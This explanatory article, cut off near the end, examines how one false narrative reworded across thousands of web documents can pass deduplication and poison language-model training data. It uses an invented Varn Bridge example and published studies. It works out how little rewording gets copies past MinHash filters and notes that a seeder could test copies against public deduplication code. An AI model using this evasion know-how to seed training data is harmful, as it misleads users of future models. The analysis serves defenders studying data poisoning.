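# Detecting one narrative reworded across many web documents in language-model training data

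## What is a repeated narrative, and why look for it in training text?

A repeated narrative is a story that appears in many web documents, in the same words or in different ones. Repeated narratives matter because language models learn from web text. Training changes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) step by step so that it better predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. Over trillions of tokens, the model picks up the facts, phrases and slants in the text. Anyone can add to that text. A seeder is a person or organisation that publishes web text to shape what future models learn. The simplest way to do this is to publish one story many times. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, named this practice "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). Its paper *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* defines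 the term as the mass production and duplication of false narratives online to manipulate what models produce.

Developers remove repeated text before training, but they mostly find it by comparing wording, so ten thousand versions of a story that share few phrases count as ten thousand different documents.

### From web page to training text

Companies rarely disclose how they prepare their training data. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in unusual detail how they built an open English dataset of 15 trillion tokens.

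The process starts with a crawl, in which a program goes from page to page and saves what it finds. Crawling at scale is expensive, so many datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. FineWeb used 96 of them. Software then extracts the main text from each page and discards menus, boilerplate and page code. The extracted text is then filtered. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues dropped adult sites with a blocklist, kept pages that a classifier scored as probably English, and used rules of thumb to remove low-quality text and text that repeats itself within a page. That left about 36 trillion tokens. None of these rules concerns whether a page is true, or who wrote it and why.

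Deduplication then removes pages that are too similar to others. FineWeb's builders used MinHash, which estimates how many short word sequences two documents share, and kept one document at random from each group of matches. This cut the total to 20 trillion tokens, and further quality filters reduced it to 15 trillion.

The last step is mixing, where the developer decides how much text from each source to use in training and how often to repeat it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model, describes a main mix of 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text, followed by a smaller mix of 100 billion tokens that draws again on the best of the first. Other developers make other choices, but *FLUX* (2026), which presents its own pipeline, calls the core design of existing Common Crawl pipelines largely homogeneous. A text that gets through one of them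 therefore has a fair chance of getting through the others.

Repetition enters at several of these points. Some of it is already on the web, in mirrors, aggregators and templated pages. Common Crawl adds more by collecting the same pages in many snapshots. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots together. This cut as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on the result barely improved. In one old snapshot they examined, the text they kept was worse than the text they removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately instead, so a page that stays online for years can appear in the dataset dozens of times.

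Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart; deduplication across the whole corpus would have left 58 million. Developers can also repeat text when they mix the training data. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, built a model for 34 European languages and repeated text in the scarcer ones up to two and a half times, so that 9.8 billion tokens of Latvian became 22.9 billion. A story planted in the Latvian text would be repeated along with the rest.

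### The Varn Bridge

As an invented example, suppose a seeder wants future models to reproduce the claim "the Varn Bridge was closed because its inspectors were bribed" as fact. The seeder uses a language model to write 10,000 articles that make this claim, each worded differently, and posts them on several hundred sites as local news, travel advice, blog posts and forum answers.

| Term | Meaning | In the Varn Bridge case |
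|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | A document or passage whose characters or tokens are identical to another's | One of the articles, copied unchanged onto a second site |
| Near-duplicate | A text that shares most of its word sequences with another | The same article with a new headline and one paragraph cut |
| Semantic duplicate | A text that says the same thing as another in different words or another language | "Nobody can drive across at Varn any more, thanks to the cash that safety examiners pocketed" |
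| Topic | What a text is about, whatever it asserts | The closure of the Varn Bridge |
| Claim | A single assertion that can be true or false | Bribery of the inspectors led to the closure |
| Narrative | A set of linked claims that together tell one story or support one conclusion | The inspectors took bribes, the ministry knew, and the minister's friends got the repair contract, so the government is corrupt |
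| Dose | The amount of seeded text a model trains on, as a count of documents or a share of tokens | 10,000 articles, or about 7 million tokens if each has 700 |

Both people and software can easily confuse a topic with a claim. An engineer's report on rust in the Varn Bridge and a newspaper piece that denies any bribery share the seeded articles' topic and much of their vocabulary, but neither makes the articles' claim. The sentence about cash and safety examiners does make that claim, though it shares hardly any words with the articles.

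The seeder's seven million tokens are only about one part in 840,000 of the main training mix in *Olmo 3*. But if few other people have written about the Varn Bridge, the seeder may have supplied nearly all the text about it, so whatever a model learns about the bridge will come mostly from the seeder.

### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

The nearest real case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts 15,046,455 articles published between June 2023 and 28 October 2026 on 88 websites in 47 languages, with around 18,000 added each day over the last month of the count. The network only republishes posts, in bulk, from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that watches for foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024 and linked it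 to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing. Unlike Pravda, the Varn seeder deliberately rewords every copy.

In April 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab tried to find out how much of this reaches training data. For *Pravda in the pipeline*, its researchers took the page addresses from the English-language Pravda site's directory for crawlers and checked how many Common Crawl had archived. The archive held 37 articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 by November 2025. That is still very little beside a single Common Crawl release, which has about 2 billion pages, and the site itself was growing much faster than the archived part of it.

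To test whether a model had absorbed propaganda of this kind, DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that had not been trained as a chatbot. DFRLab gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. When given the opening of a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times during 2023, and DFRLab thinks this is probably why. That may well be right, but a single article isn't enough to establish the link. Doing so would require a comparison with articles that Common Crawl had saved only once or twice.

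In other attempts, DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any content from Reliable Russian News, an outlet of the Russian operation Doppelgänger, even though the outlet had nearly 10,000 archived pages. It also failed with the main websites of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms, because those sites load their text through JavaScript. Common Crawl's program does not run JavaScript, so the archive had saved empty pages. The model did reproduce, nearly verbatim, a Chinese state television press release that the same network carried in a form crawlers can read.

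DFRLab cautions that a page in Common Crawl is not necessarily in anyone's training set, since Meta and other developers filter and deduplicate first. It also notes that Llama 3.1's knowledge stops in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so the test can't show whether any model has learned from Pravda. The audit's headline conclusion, that training data is already compromised, is stronger than these caveats justify. It is based on one recited RT article, a press release and some contact details of PR firms.

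The failure with Reliable Russian News is also hard to interpret. It may be a sign, as DFRLab reads it, that archived pages need not end up in a model. But a model that can't recite a page may still have trained on it and kept the gist. That should be the usual outcome for a story told in 10,000 wordings, because no single text recurs often enough for the model to memorize it. An investigator would therefore learn almost nothing about the Varn Bridge story from a recitation test.

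### Training and live search

A chatbot can also repeat a seeded story that was never in its training data. Many assistants use retrieval, which means they search the web when a user asks a question, load the pages they find into the prompt and answer from those. Retrieval can bring in a page published that morning, but an operator can block a site. Text that has shaped the model's weights affects answers without any search and without a source the user could check. DFRLab sees no remedy for such text short of a full, very expensive retraining, and points to an experiment in which as few as 250 malicious documents compromised a model's answers.

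Most audits of chatbots measure retrieval. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked four chatbots about the invasion of Ukraine in five languages, and almost one-fifth of the responses cited Russian state-attributed sources. The American Sunlight Project used a rate of about 18% from ISD's work to estimate that chatbot users in the EU see at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month, so that estimate is also about retrieval.

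For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian and 4.0% of answers in Latvian. Most of those citations were to overt Russian state media and institutions, and only 1% were to the Pravda network. Exposure to these sources did not rise before the vote, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants choose sources.

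People disagree about what such citations mean. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small peer-reviewed audit, found little evidence of manipulation and pointed instead to data voids, subjects with hardly any credible writing to retrieve. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) agrees that the voids exist but argues that adversaries can create and exploit them. In GDI's test, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers each. The questions came from known data voids, so the rate reflects the worst case, not ordinary use. This disagreement is about search results and doesn't settle what happens in training.

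China's ordinary state media provide better evidence about training than any seeder does. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set, for documents that share long sequences of words with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was between about 3% and 24%. As in the Varn Bridge example, a small share of the whole dataset can be a large share of its documents on one subject.

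Waight and colleagues tested the effect by further training Llama 2 13B on scripted news. After 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state media on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did general Chinese web text, so the scripted content itself seems to matter. However, Llama 2 13B is a small model with relatively little Chinese in its original training data, and the scripted news was concentrated at the end of its training. In a commercial model's training data, the same documents would be scattered among trillions of tokens. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional, but they worry that states will start to influence models this way on purpose.

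### Why blocking sites is not enough

A simple defence is to leave out known propaganda sites. Bergmanis and colleagues did this with blocklists for their European model but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. Because this removed documents by topic, it presumably took out sober history and rebuttals along with the propaganda.

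Blocklists fall short because this kind of text spreads beyond the sites it comes from. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched came from a known government or news domain. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the documents that supported a Russian propaganda narrative, because mainstream outlets also carried such content. When GDI applied an exclusion list of 191 sites to Claude's web searches, those sites almost disappeared from the results, but the number of answers that agreed with the contested claim barely changed. The sample of 34 is too small to prove much.

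A developer who wants to find the Varn Bridge story therefore has to search the text for it, wherever someone has posted it. Waight and colleagues searched the text by matching wording, so they would not have counted a scripted article that someone had retold in fresh sentences. Their 1.64% figure can't be used to estimate how many such retellings there are.

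## Why do exact matching and MinHash miss a reworded copy?

Developers mostly compare wording by checking, often in successive steps, for identical documents, long repeated passages, and pairs of documents that share many short word sequences. All three methods need some stretch of text to stay the same, and rewording breaks it up.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that people rarely express an idea in identical words unless one text derives from the other or both quote a common source. A long identical passage is therefore strong evidence of copying, which makes wording a reasonable thing to match on. But the lack of such a passage is much weaker evidence that two texts were written independently, especially now that a language model can rewrite an article in seconds.

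### Identical documents

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, and the same text always gives the same number. A program can hash every document and keep only the first one with each number, without comparing documents pair by pair. This takes little enough computation to run on the largest collections. The developer Reflection reports cutting 245 billion web pages to 97 billion documents this way (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

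If a single letter differs, the hash is different. Developers can remove trivial differences before hashing. For example, *AQL-Lite* (2026) describes an Arabic pipeline that first collapses white space and standardises punctuation. But replacing "closed" with "shut" still changes the hash. Exact matching would delete only the Varn Bridge articles that someone had copied unchanged onto a second site.

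### Repeated passages

Lee and colleagues also wanted to remove passages that recur in otherwise different documents. They joined all the documents into one long sequence and built a suffix array, a sorted list of every suffix (the text from a given position to the end). For the word "banana", the sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The neighbours "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in the word. Likewise, two copies of a passage in a corpus produce neighbouring suffixes that begin with the same text. A program can find all the copies by going through the list once and comparing the start of each suffix with the start of the next.

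Lee and colleagues removed repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. In C4, a web dataset whose builders had already deduplicated it with a simpler method, 7.18% of the tokens were in such passages. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times.

If the Varn seeder pasted the same ministry statement into every article, this method would find the statement and delete the extra copies, leaving the rest of each article in place. To evade this, the seeder only has to avoid repeating any run of 50 tokens, which ordinary rewording does.

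### Shared word sequences

The third method is meant to find near-duplicates. It splits each document into overlapping word sequences, called shingles or n-grams, and compares the sets from two documents. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct sequences in both documents divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing.

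Take the sentence "The Varn Bridge was closed because its inspectors were bribed", and a second version with the fifth and tenth words changed. Each has ten words and therefore six five-word sequences:

| Original | Second version |
|---|---|
| the Varn Bridge was **closed** | the Varn Bridge was **shut** |
| Varn Bridge was **closed** because | Varn Bridge was **shut** because |
| Bridge was **closed** because its | Bridge was **shut** because its |
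| was **closed** because its inspectors | was **shut** because its inspectors |
| **closed** because its inspectors were | **shut** because its inspectors were |
| because its inspectors were **bribed** | because its inspectors were **bought** |

No sequence on the left appears on the right, so the Jaccard similarity is 0, even though eight of the ten words are the same and in the same places. The similarity is also 0 for a text of any length if every fifth word is new, because any five words in a row then include a new one.

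Shorter sequences are more likely to survive rewording. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which documents a Somali web corpus, uses three-word sequences, and the two Varn sentences share 4 of 12, a similarity of 0.33. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) uses five-character sequences, which would raise the similarity to 0.6. Both pipelines require a similarity of 0.8 to treat two texts as duplicates, so even this very light edit falls below the threshold. The version from the previous section, in which safety examiners pocketed cash, shares no three-word sequences with the original and hardly any five-character ones.

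MinHash still catches some disguised copies. It ignores the order of the sequences, so a seeder gains almost nothing by moving paragraphs around. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a pipeline that also lowercases text and strips punctuation and accents before splitting it into sequences, so changing any of these makes no difference either.

### MinHash and banding

A billion documents form about 500 million billion pairs, far too many to compare directly. MinHash reduces each document to a short signature from which a program can estimate Jaccard similarity. The program runs every sequence in a document through a hash function and keeps only the smallest result. It repeats this with many hash functions, and the list of smallest results is the signature.

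For any one hash function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest hash equals their Jaccard similarity. In the pool of distinct sequences from both documents, each sequence is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The documents' smallest hashes match exactly when the sequence with the pool's smallest hash appears in both, so the chance of a match is the number of shared sequences divided by the number in the pool, which is the Jaccard similarity.

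Comparing all the signatures would still take too long, so the program cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* hashes. It flags two documents as a possible match if all *r* hashes agree in at least one band, which it can find by sorting documents into groups with the same band. For two documents with similarity *s*:

- All the hashes in a given band agree with probability *s*^*r*.
- At least one hash in that band differs with probability 1 − *s*^*r*.
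- No band matches with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.
- At least one band matches with probability **1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b***.

For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used five-word sequences and 112 hashes, split into 14 bands of 8. If two documents have a similarity of 0.8, all 8 hashes in a given band match with probability 0.8^8, or about 0.17. The chance that no band matches is then 0.83^14, or about 8%, so the program flags the pair about 92% of the time. The RefinedWeb pipeline used 450 bands of 20 hashes, which gives a sharper cut-off but needs far more computation.

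The table shows the formula's results for both settings. The second column gives roughly how many randomly chosen words an editor would have to replace to lower a copy to each similarity. These estimates assume that the text repeats no five-word sequence and that the replacements create no new matches.

| Jaccard similarity | Words replaced per 100 | Chance of a flag, FineWeb | Chance of a flag, RefinedWeb |
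|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 5% | 1 in 2,300 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 64 million |
| 0.1 | 29 | 1 in 7 million | practically none |

Replacing eight words in a hundred is enough to get most copies past FineWeb's filter. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports that MinHash effectively captured "lightly paraphrased or reordered text". By this calculation, that is true only if "lightly" means a few words in a hundred. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) similarly describes such methods as catching texts that differ by only a few words.

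Suppose every pair of the 10,000 Varn articles has a similarity of 0.1. This assumption favors the filter, because two 500-word articles would have to share about 90 of their 496 sequences to be that similar. The articles form about 50 million pairs, and FineWeb's settings would flag about seven of them on average. Removing the duplicates would therefore delete at most about seven articles and leave over 9,990.

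Jaccard similarity also misses partial copies, because the unshared text in a long document lowers the score. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports a further test on a corpus of old Polish texts after MinHash had removed the near-duplicates. Of 2,944 documents sampled for a held-out test set, 180 (about 6%) still had at least half their content somewhere in the training text.

### Why a looser threshold does not help

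Lowering the similarity threshold enough to catch a retelling would also flag unrelated pages, because they often share more wording than a story and its retelling do.

Suppose two local news pages each have 300 words, of which 200 are the same cookie notice and subscription offer. The pages share 196 of their 396 distinct five-word sequences, a similarity of about 0.5, even though one could be about a school fair and the other about a burst pipe. A threshold low enough to catch the Varn articles, at 0.1, would also merge these two pages.

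Even at strict settings, near-duplicate detection can mistake different pages built from the same template for copies. Lee and colleagues show two nearly identical C4 pages that their method flagged as near-duplicates, although one advertises flights from Halifax to Basel and the other flights from Maui to Dubrovnik. Losing one of those pages does little harm, but the same can happen when the few words that differ are important, as in two court notices with different names and verdicts.

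Clustering makes such mistakes worse. In FineWeb's pipeline, if A matches C and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B have no matching band. With a loose threshold, a chain of pages with similar footers could put a whole news site in one cluster.

A loose search also produces an enormous number of possible matches. If FineWeb's 112 hashes were split into 112 bands of one, the program would flag nearly every pair with a similarity of 0.1. It would also flag about 68% of pairs with a similarity of 0.01, which is the similarity of two 500-word articles that share only a fourteen-word copyright notice. *SomaliWeb v1* uses a milder version of this approach. Its 16 bands of 4 flag nearly two-thirds of pairs at a similarity of 0.5, and the program then computes each flagged pair's exact similarity and keeps only those at 0.8 or above. The loose search misses few true near-duplicates,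 but the 0.8 cutoff still rejects reworded copies. No choice of bands will flag two texts that share no sequence, as in the example with every fifth word changed.

### What pipelines do now

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe much the same methods. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* first removes identical documents, which make up 66% of the total. MinHash with an exact Jaccard check then removes 24% of the remaining 12.7 billion, and a suffix-array step that also matches text with small differences removes repeated boilerplate. The pipeline runs MinHash separately on 32 parts of the data, so it never compares near-duplicates in different parts.

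Reflection's pipeline for Beam removes identical documents, uses MinHash to find possible matches, and then compares each pair by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Near-duplicate removal cut the web text from 111 trillion tokens to about 53 trillion, excluding the non-English partition, which Reflection processed separately. Reflection accepts some false matches for speed and skips the edit-distance check for some very long documents and very repetitive clusters.

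An edit-distance check can remove false matches, but it can't recover lightly reworded copies that MinHash missed, because the program checks only pairs that MinHash has already flagged. The two Varn sentences differ by two substitutions in ten words, so their edit similarity is 0.8, just below the score that Lee and colleagues required when they used the same kind of check. MinHash would never flag this pair, so the program wouldn't check it even if the required score were lower.

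Smaller projects mostly copy the standard recipe. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), on a Turkish model, and *From Zero to Hero* (2026), on an Armenian corpus, both report using FineWeb's 14 bands of 8. The Armenian team also compared its program with NeMo Curator, a widely available tool, on 100,000 documents. The two programs made the same decision for 99.2% of them, although one used word sequences and the other character sequences. A seeder who gets past one such program can therefore expect to get past most of the others.

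Some projects treat copies as a sign of quality. Alrashed and Orabona combined several public datasets in each of three languages and built a subset from documents that appeared in at least two datasets, reasoning that separate teams had judged them worth keeping. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on European Portuguese, keeps one document from each cluster but attaches a suggested training weight that grows with the size of the cluster, up to a cap. Both methods may well improve ordinary web text, but they could also sometimes give more weight to a seeder's unreworded copies when a pipeline detects them.

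A few projects also compare texts by meaning, usually in smaller datasets. In *DecomposeRL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) ran MinHash on a collection of claims for fact-checking and found that it missed paraphrased pairs, so they added a pass with embeddings. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for the later stages of training, offers the same combination.

### Reworded test questions

The best evidence on how wording checks handle rewording comes from benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. A model that has seen the test questions during training gets a misleadingly high score, so developers search their training data for those questions and remove what they find. This process, called decontamination, usually relies on shared word sequences, as deduplication does.

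In the 2023 paper *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues had a language model reword benchmark questions, changing "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", for example, to "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". They then used three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, to test a detector that looks for shared ten-word sequences. The detector's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall and precision, was between 0.82 and 1 on unchanged questions but 0 on reworded questions in all three subjects.

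Training on the missed questions still raised a model's test score. Llama 2 13B went from 54.8 to 85.9 on the original MMLU test after 16 passes over reworded questions and answer options, which is far more exposure than a model would normally get from web text.

The score of zero partly reflects how Yang and colleagues made their questions. Their program checked each rewording with a detector and tried again if the detector flagged it. The score is therefore a poor estimate of how often a detector misses accidental rewordings, but the procedure is a fair model of how a determined seeder would work. FineWeb's deduplication code is public, so a seeder could run it on the Varn articles and rewrite any that matched.

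Later work looked at equivalents that nobody had designed to escape. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all its later training data for semantic duplicates of benchmark problems. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for about 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming competitions. They then ran published decontamination methods on the pairs they had confirmed:

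| Method | Share of CodeForces pairs removed | Share of MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Match of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared 13-token sequence (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| MinHash at 0.8 plus 13-token overlap | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All the methods they tried, together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These rates probably don't carry over directly to news stories. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem, so some pairs differ more than two versions of one article would. Olmo's developers had already decontaminated the data, which may have removed some of the duplicates that were easier to detect. Even so, the result makes it hard to dismiss the 2023 finding as a product of rewording meant to evade detection.

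Developers know that exact matching misses reworded text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a check for shared eight-token sequences and says that a paraphrased or translated test item "will not be found".

A search for exact word sequences can still find some reworded copies. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.4 was asked to rewrite sentences of 20 to 50 words from 10,000 web documents to avoid direct plagiarism. An exact search traced 65.5% of the rewritten sentences to the right document, and a search that also accepts similar words traced 84.3%. So a language model's rewording often leaves short phrases intact, even when the whole text falls far below a deduplication threshold. However, 10,000 documents is a tiny collection, and among billions the same short phrases would appear in many unrelated pages. The test also started with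 sentences whose sources were known to be in the collection, whereas a developer who has never heard of the Varn Bridge would not know what to search for.

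## Does a reworded copy teach a model as much as an exact one?

Rewording gets the Varn Bridge articles past the filters, but it might also weaken their effect on a model. A model that trains on the same text many times tends to memorize it, which is one reason developers remove duplicates. If ten thousand different wordings affected a model much less than ten thousand identical copies, it would matter less that the filters miss the reworded ones.

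Repeating a text in training data can enable a model to reproduce it word for word, and can also lead the model to assert the text's claim or rely on it when answering other questions. Rewording the text makes the model much less able to reproduce it but seems to do little to stop the model from learning the claim, and varied documents can teach the claim better than exact copies do. A model might therefore tell someone planning a trip that Varn's bridge inspectors are corrupt without being able to complete a single sentence from the seeder's articles.

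### Memory for the wording

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much an altered copy adds to a model's memory of the original. They used Llama 2 7B to generate 200 passages of 100 tokens each, inserted half into public-domain books and held back the other half for comparison. Each inserted passage appeared ten times, once in its original form and nine times with changes. They then trained a small existing model, usually GPT-Neo 1.3B, for one pass through the books.

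The researchers used a membership test to see what the model had retained. This kind of test uses a model's output probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data, since a model usually assigns higher probability to text it has trained on. The test's score, called the AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random planted passage above a random unplanted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

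Shilov and colleagues also ran the experiment with different numbers of exact copies to convert each score into an equivalent number of exact copies. In one run with ten tokens replaced in each altered copy, the original and its nine altered copies gave the same score as 6.36 exact copies. Subtracting one for the original leaves 5.36 for the nine altered copies, so each added, on average, about 0.6 times as much as an exact copy (5.36/9). The researchers call this number the exact duplicate equivalent. It is 1 for an altered copy that adds as much as an exact one and 0 for one that adds nothing.

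The table gives their averages over five runs. The last column applies the MinHash formula from the previous section to a whole document edited at the same rate. That calculation treats tokens as words, so it is only a rough guide.

| Tokens replaced per 100 | Exact duplicate equivalent | Chance that FineWeb's settings flag the copy and the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | over 99% |
| 5 | 0.78 | 30% |
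| 10 | 0.65 | 1% |
| 15 | 0.52 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 1 in 660,000 |
| 50 | 0.19 | practically none |

A seeder who replaces one word in ten would therefore get nearly every copy past the filter and keep about two-thirds of an exact copy's effect on memorization. The results were similar for models from Google, Microsoft and Meta. The model could also memorize a passage that was interrupted by unrelated text. When Shilov and colleagues inserted ten random tokens after every twenty, each copy still had 0.70 times the effect of an exact one.

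Real paraphrases did much worse. Shilov and colleagues asked three language models to paraphrase the passages, and the results depended on how much of the wording each one left in place:

| Paraphrasing model | Exact duplicate equivalent | Four-token sequences shared with the original, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.13 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 29 |

Keeping the meaning made little difference. A copy garbled by replacing 15 tokens with random ones was worth 0.43 of an exact copy, more than any of the paraphrases. With ten tokens replaced, the figure was 0.65 when the new words fitted the context and 0.54 when they were random. Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorization is mostly syntactic, meaning it depends much more on particular tokens recurring together than on their meaning.

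Imperial College London's summary of this work, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), groups modified and reworded text together and describes both as contributing nearly as much to memorization as exact copies. This is fair for a copy with a few words changed, but the best paraphrases contributed only a third as much as an exact copy.

Because a membership test can detect traces too faint for a model to recite, Shilov and colleagues also tested recitation. They gave models the first 50 tokens of each planted passage and scored how closely the continuation matched the real one, with 1 meaning identical. GPT-Neo 2.7B averaged 0.34 after training on ten exact copies, 0.20 when nine of the ten copies had ten tokens replaced, and 0.11 after training on the original only once. Rewording reduced recitation too, though even ten exact copies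 produced little of it.

These models are small by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues gave them extra training instead of training them from scratch. They warn that meaning may matter more in larger models. Their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, learned slightly more from altered copies than the larger ones did, which may mean that small models depend more on surface patterns. But the 1.3-billion and 2.7-billion-parameter models gave similar results, so there is no clear trend to extrapolate.

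Slightly altered copies are common even when nobody plants them. Shilov and colleagues studied SlimPajama, a training set of 627 billion tokens whose builders had removed near-duplicate documents. They took 100 passages that each still appeared about 1,000 times and searched 5% of the data for altered versions. Scaled up to the whole dataset, the count was more than 20,000 altered versions per passage, each within 50 edits of the original. Some came from templated text, such as Wikipedia's articles on French communes, which differ in little more than the name and a few facts.

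Shilov and colleagues suggest that someone could use altered copies to make a model memorize misinformation despite deduplication. But a model can memorize a false statement without asserting it, and the researchers never asked a model whether anything was true.

### Learning the claim

The results of two experiments from 2024 seemed to conflict on whether paraphrases help a model learn facts. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that adding paraphrases of biographies raised a model's recall of the facts in them from 9.7% to 96.6%. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues inserted fictional facts at intervals during a model's pretraining. The model learned a little from each exposure and later forgot part of it, and it learned the facts less well from paraphrases than from exact copies.

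*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on batch size, the number of text chunks a model processes before each weight update. The researchers trained OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on 36 recent research papers, court opinions and medical case reports. Some models trained on the originals repeatedly, while others cycled through each original and nine paraphrases of it. Ordinary web text filled the rest of each batch.

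With small batches, repeating the original helped for about 20 exposures. Scores then fell sharply because the model overfitted, matching the exact text so closely that it did worse on other phrasings. With paraphrases, the model kept improving until about 40 exposures. Only models with at least 7 billion parameters benefited from paraphrases, which slightly harmed the 1-billion-parameter model. The advantage almost disappeared with batches of 256, which include more ordinary text and so also prevent overfitting. At that batch size, repeating the original was slightly better for questions about stated facts in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

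Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96, and Chang and colleagues used 2,048, so their results fit this pattern. Batch size is a reasonable explanation for why the two results disagree, though the experiments also differed in other ways, such as the length of the text chunks.

The most relevant run for a seeder is one that Lee, Huang and colleagues designed to resemble pretraining, because developers pretrain large models with large batches. The researchers resumed OLMo 2 7B from a saved point in its original training, with its original data and batches of 1,024, and added the documents for 100 steps. They also tried "auxiliary views," which explain the same material as a blog post, a textbook chapter, or questions and answers. Every version had the same number of tokens about the material.

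| Added text | Score for completing factual sentences | Multiple choice, stated facts | Multiple choice, inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals, repeated | −10.00 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | −11.99 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The score in the second column is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right ending, so numbers closer to zero are better. Under these conditions, paraphrases and exact copies taught the facts about equally well in all three tests.

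The experiment in the last row separates the two effects of repetition. The model trained only on auxiliary views was the worst of the four trained models at completing sentences close to the originals' wording. But it was the best at picking the right answers, even though the auxiliary views contained the tested phrases less often than the originals did.

The gains are modest, and the run was short. The subject matter was also real and complicated, so explanations could add something to it, which may not be true of a simple rumour. Still, the Varn seeder's mix of local news, travel advice and forum answers is closer to a set of auxiliary views than to nine paraphrases of one article.

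### Implanting a false claim

A seeder wants a model to accept something false, which may be harder than teaching it something true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. A language model turned each description into 40,000 documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers then took Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been trained as a chatbot, and trained it further on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

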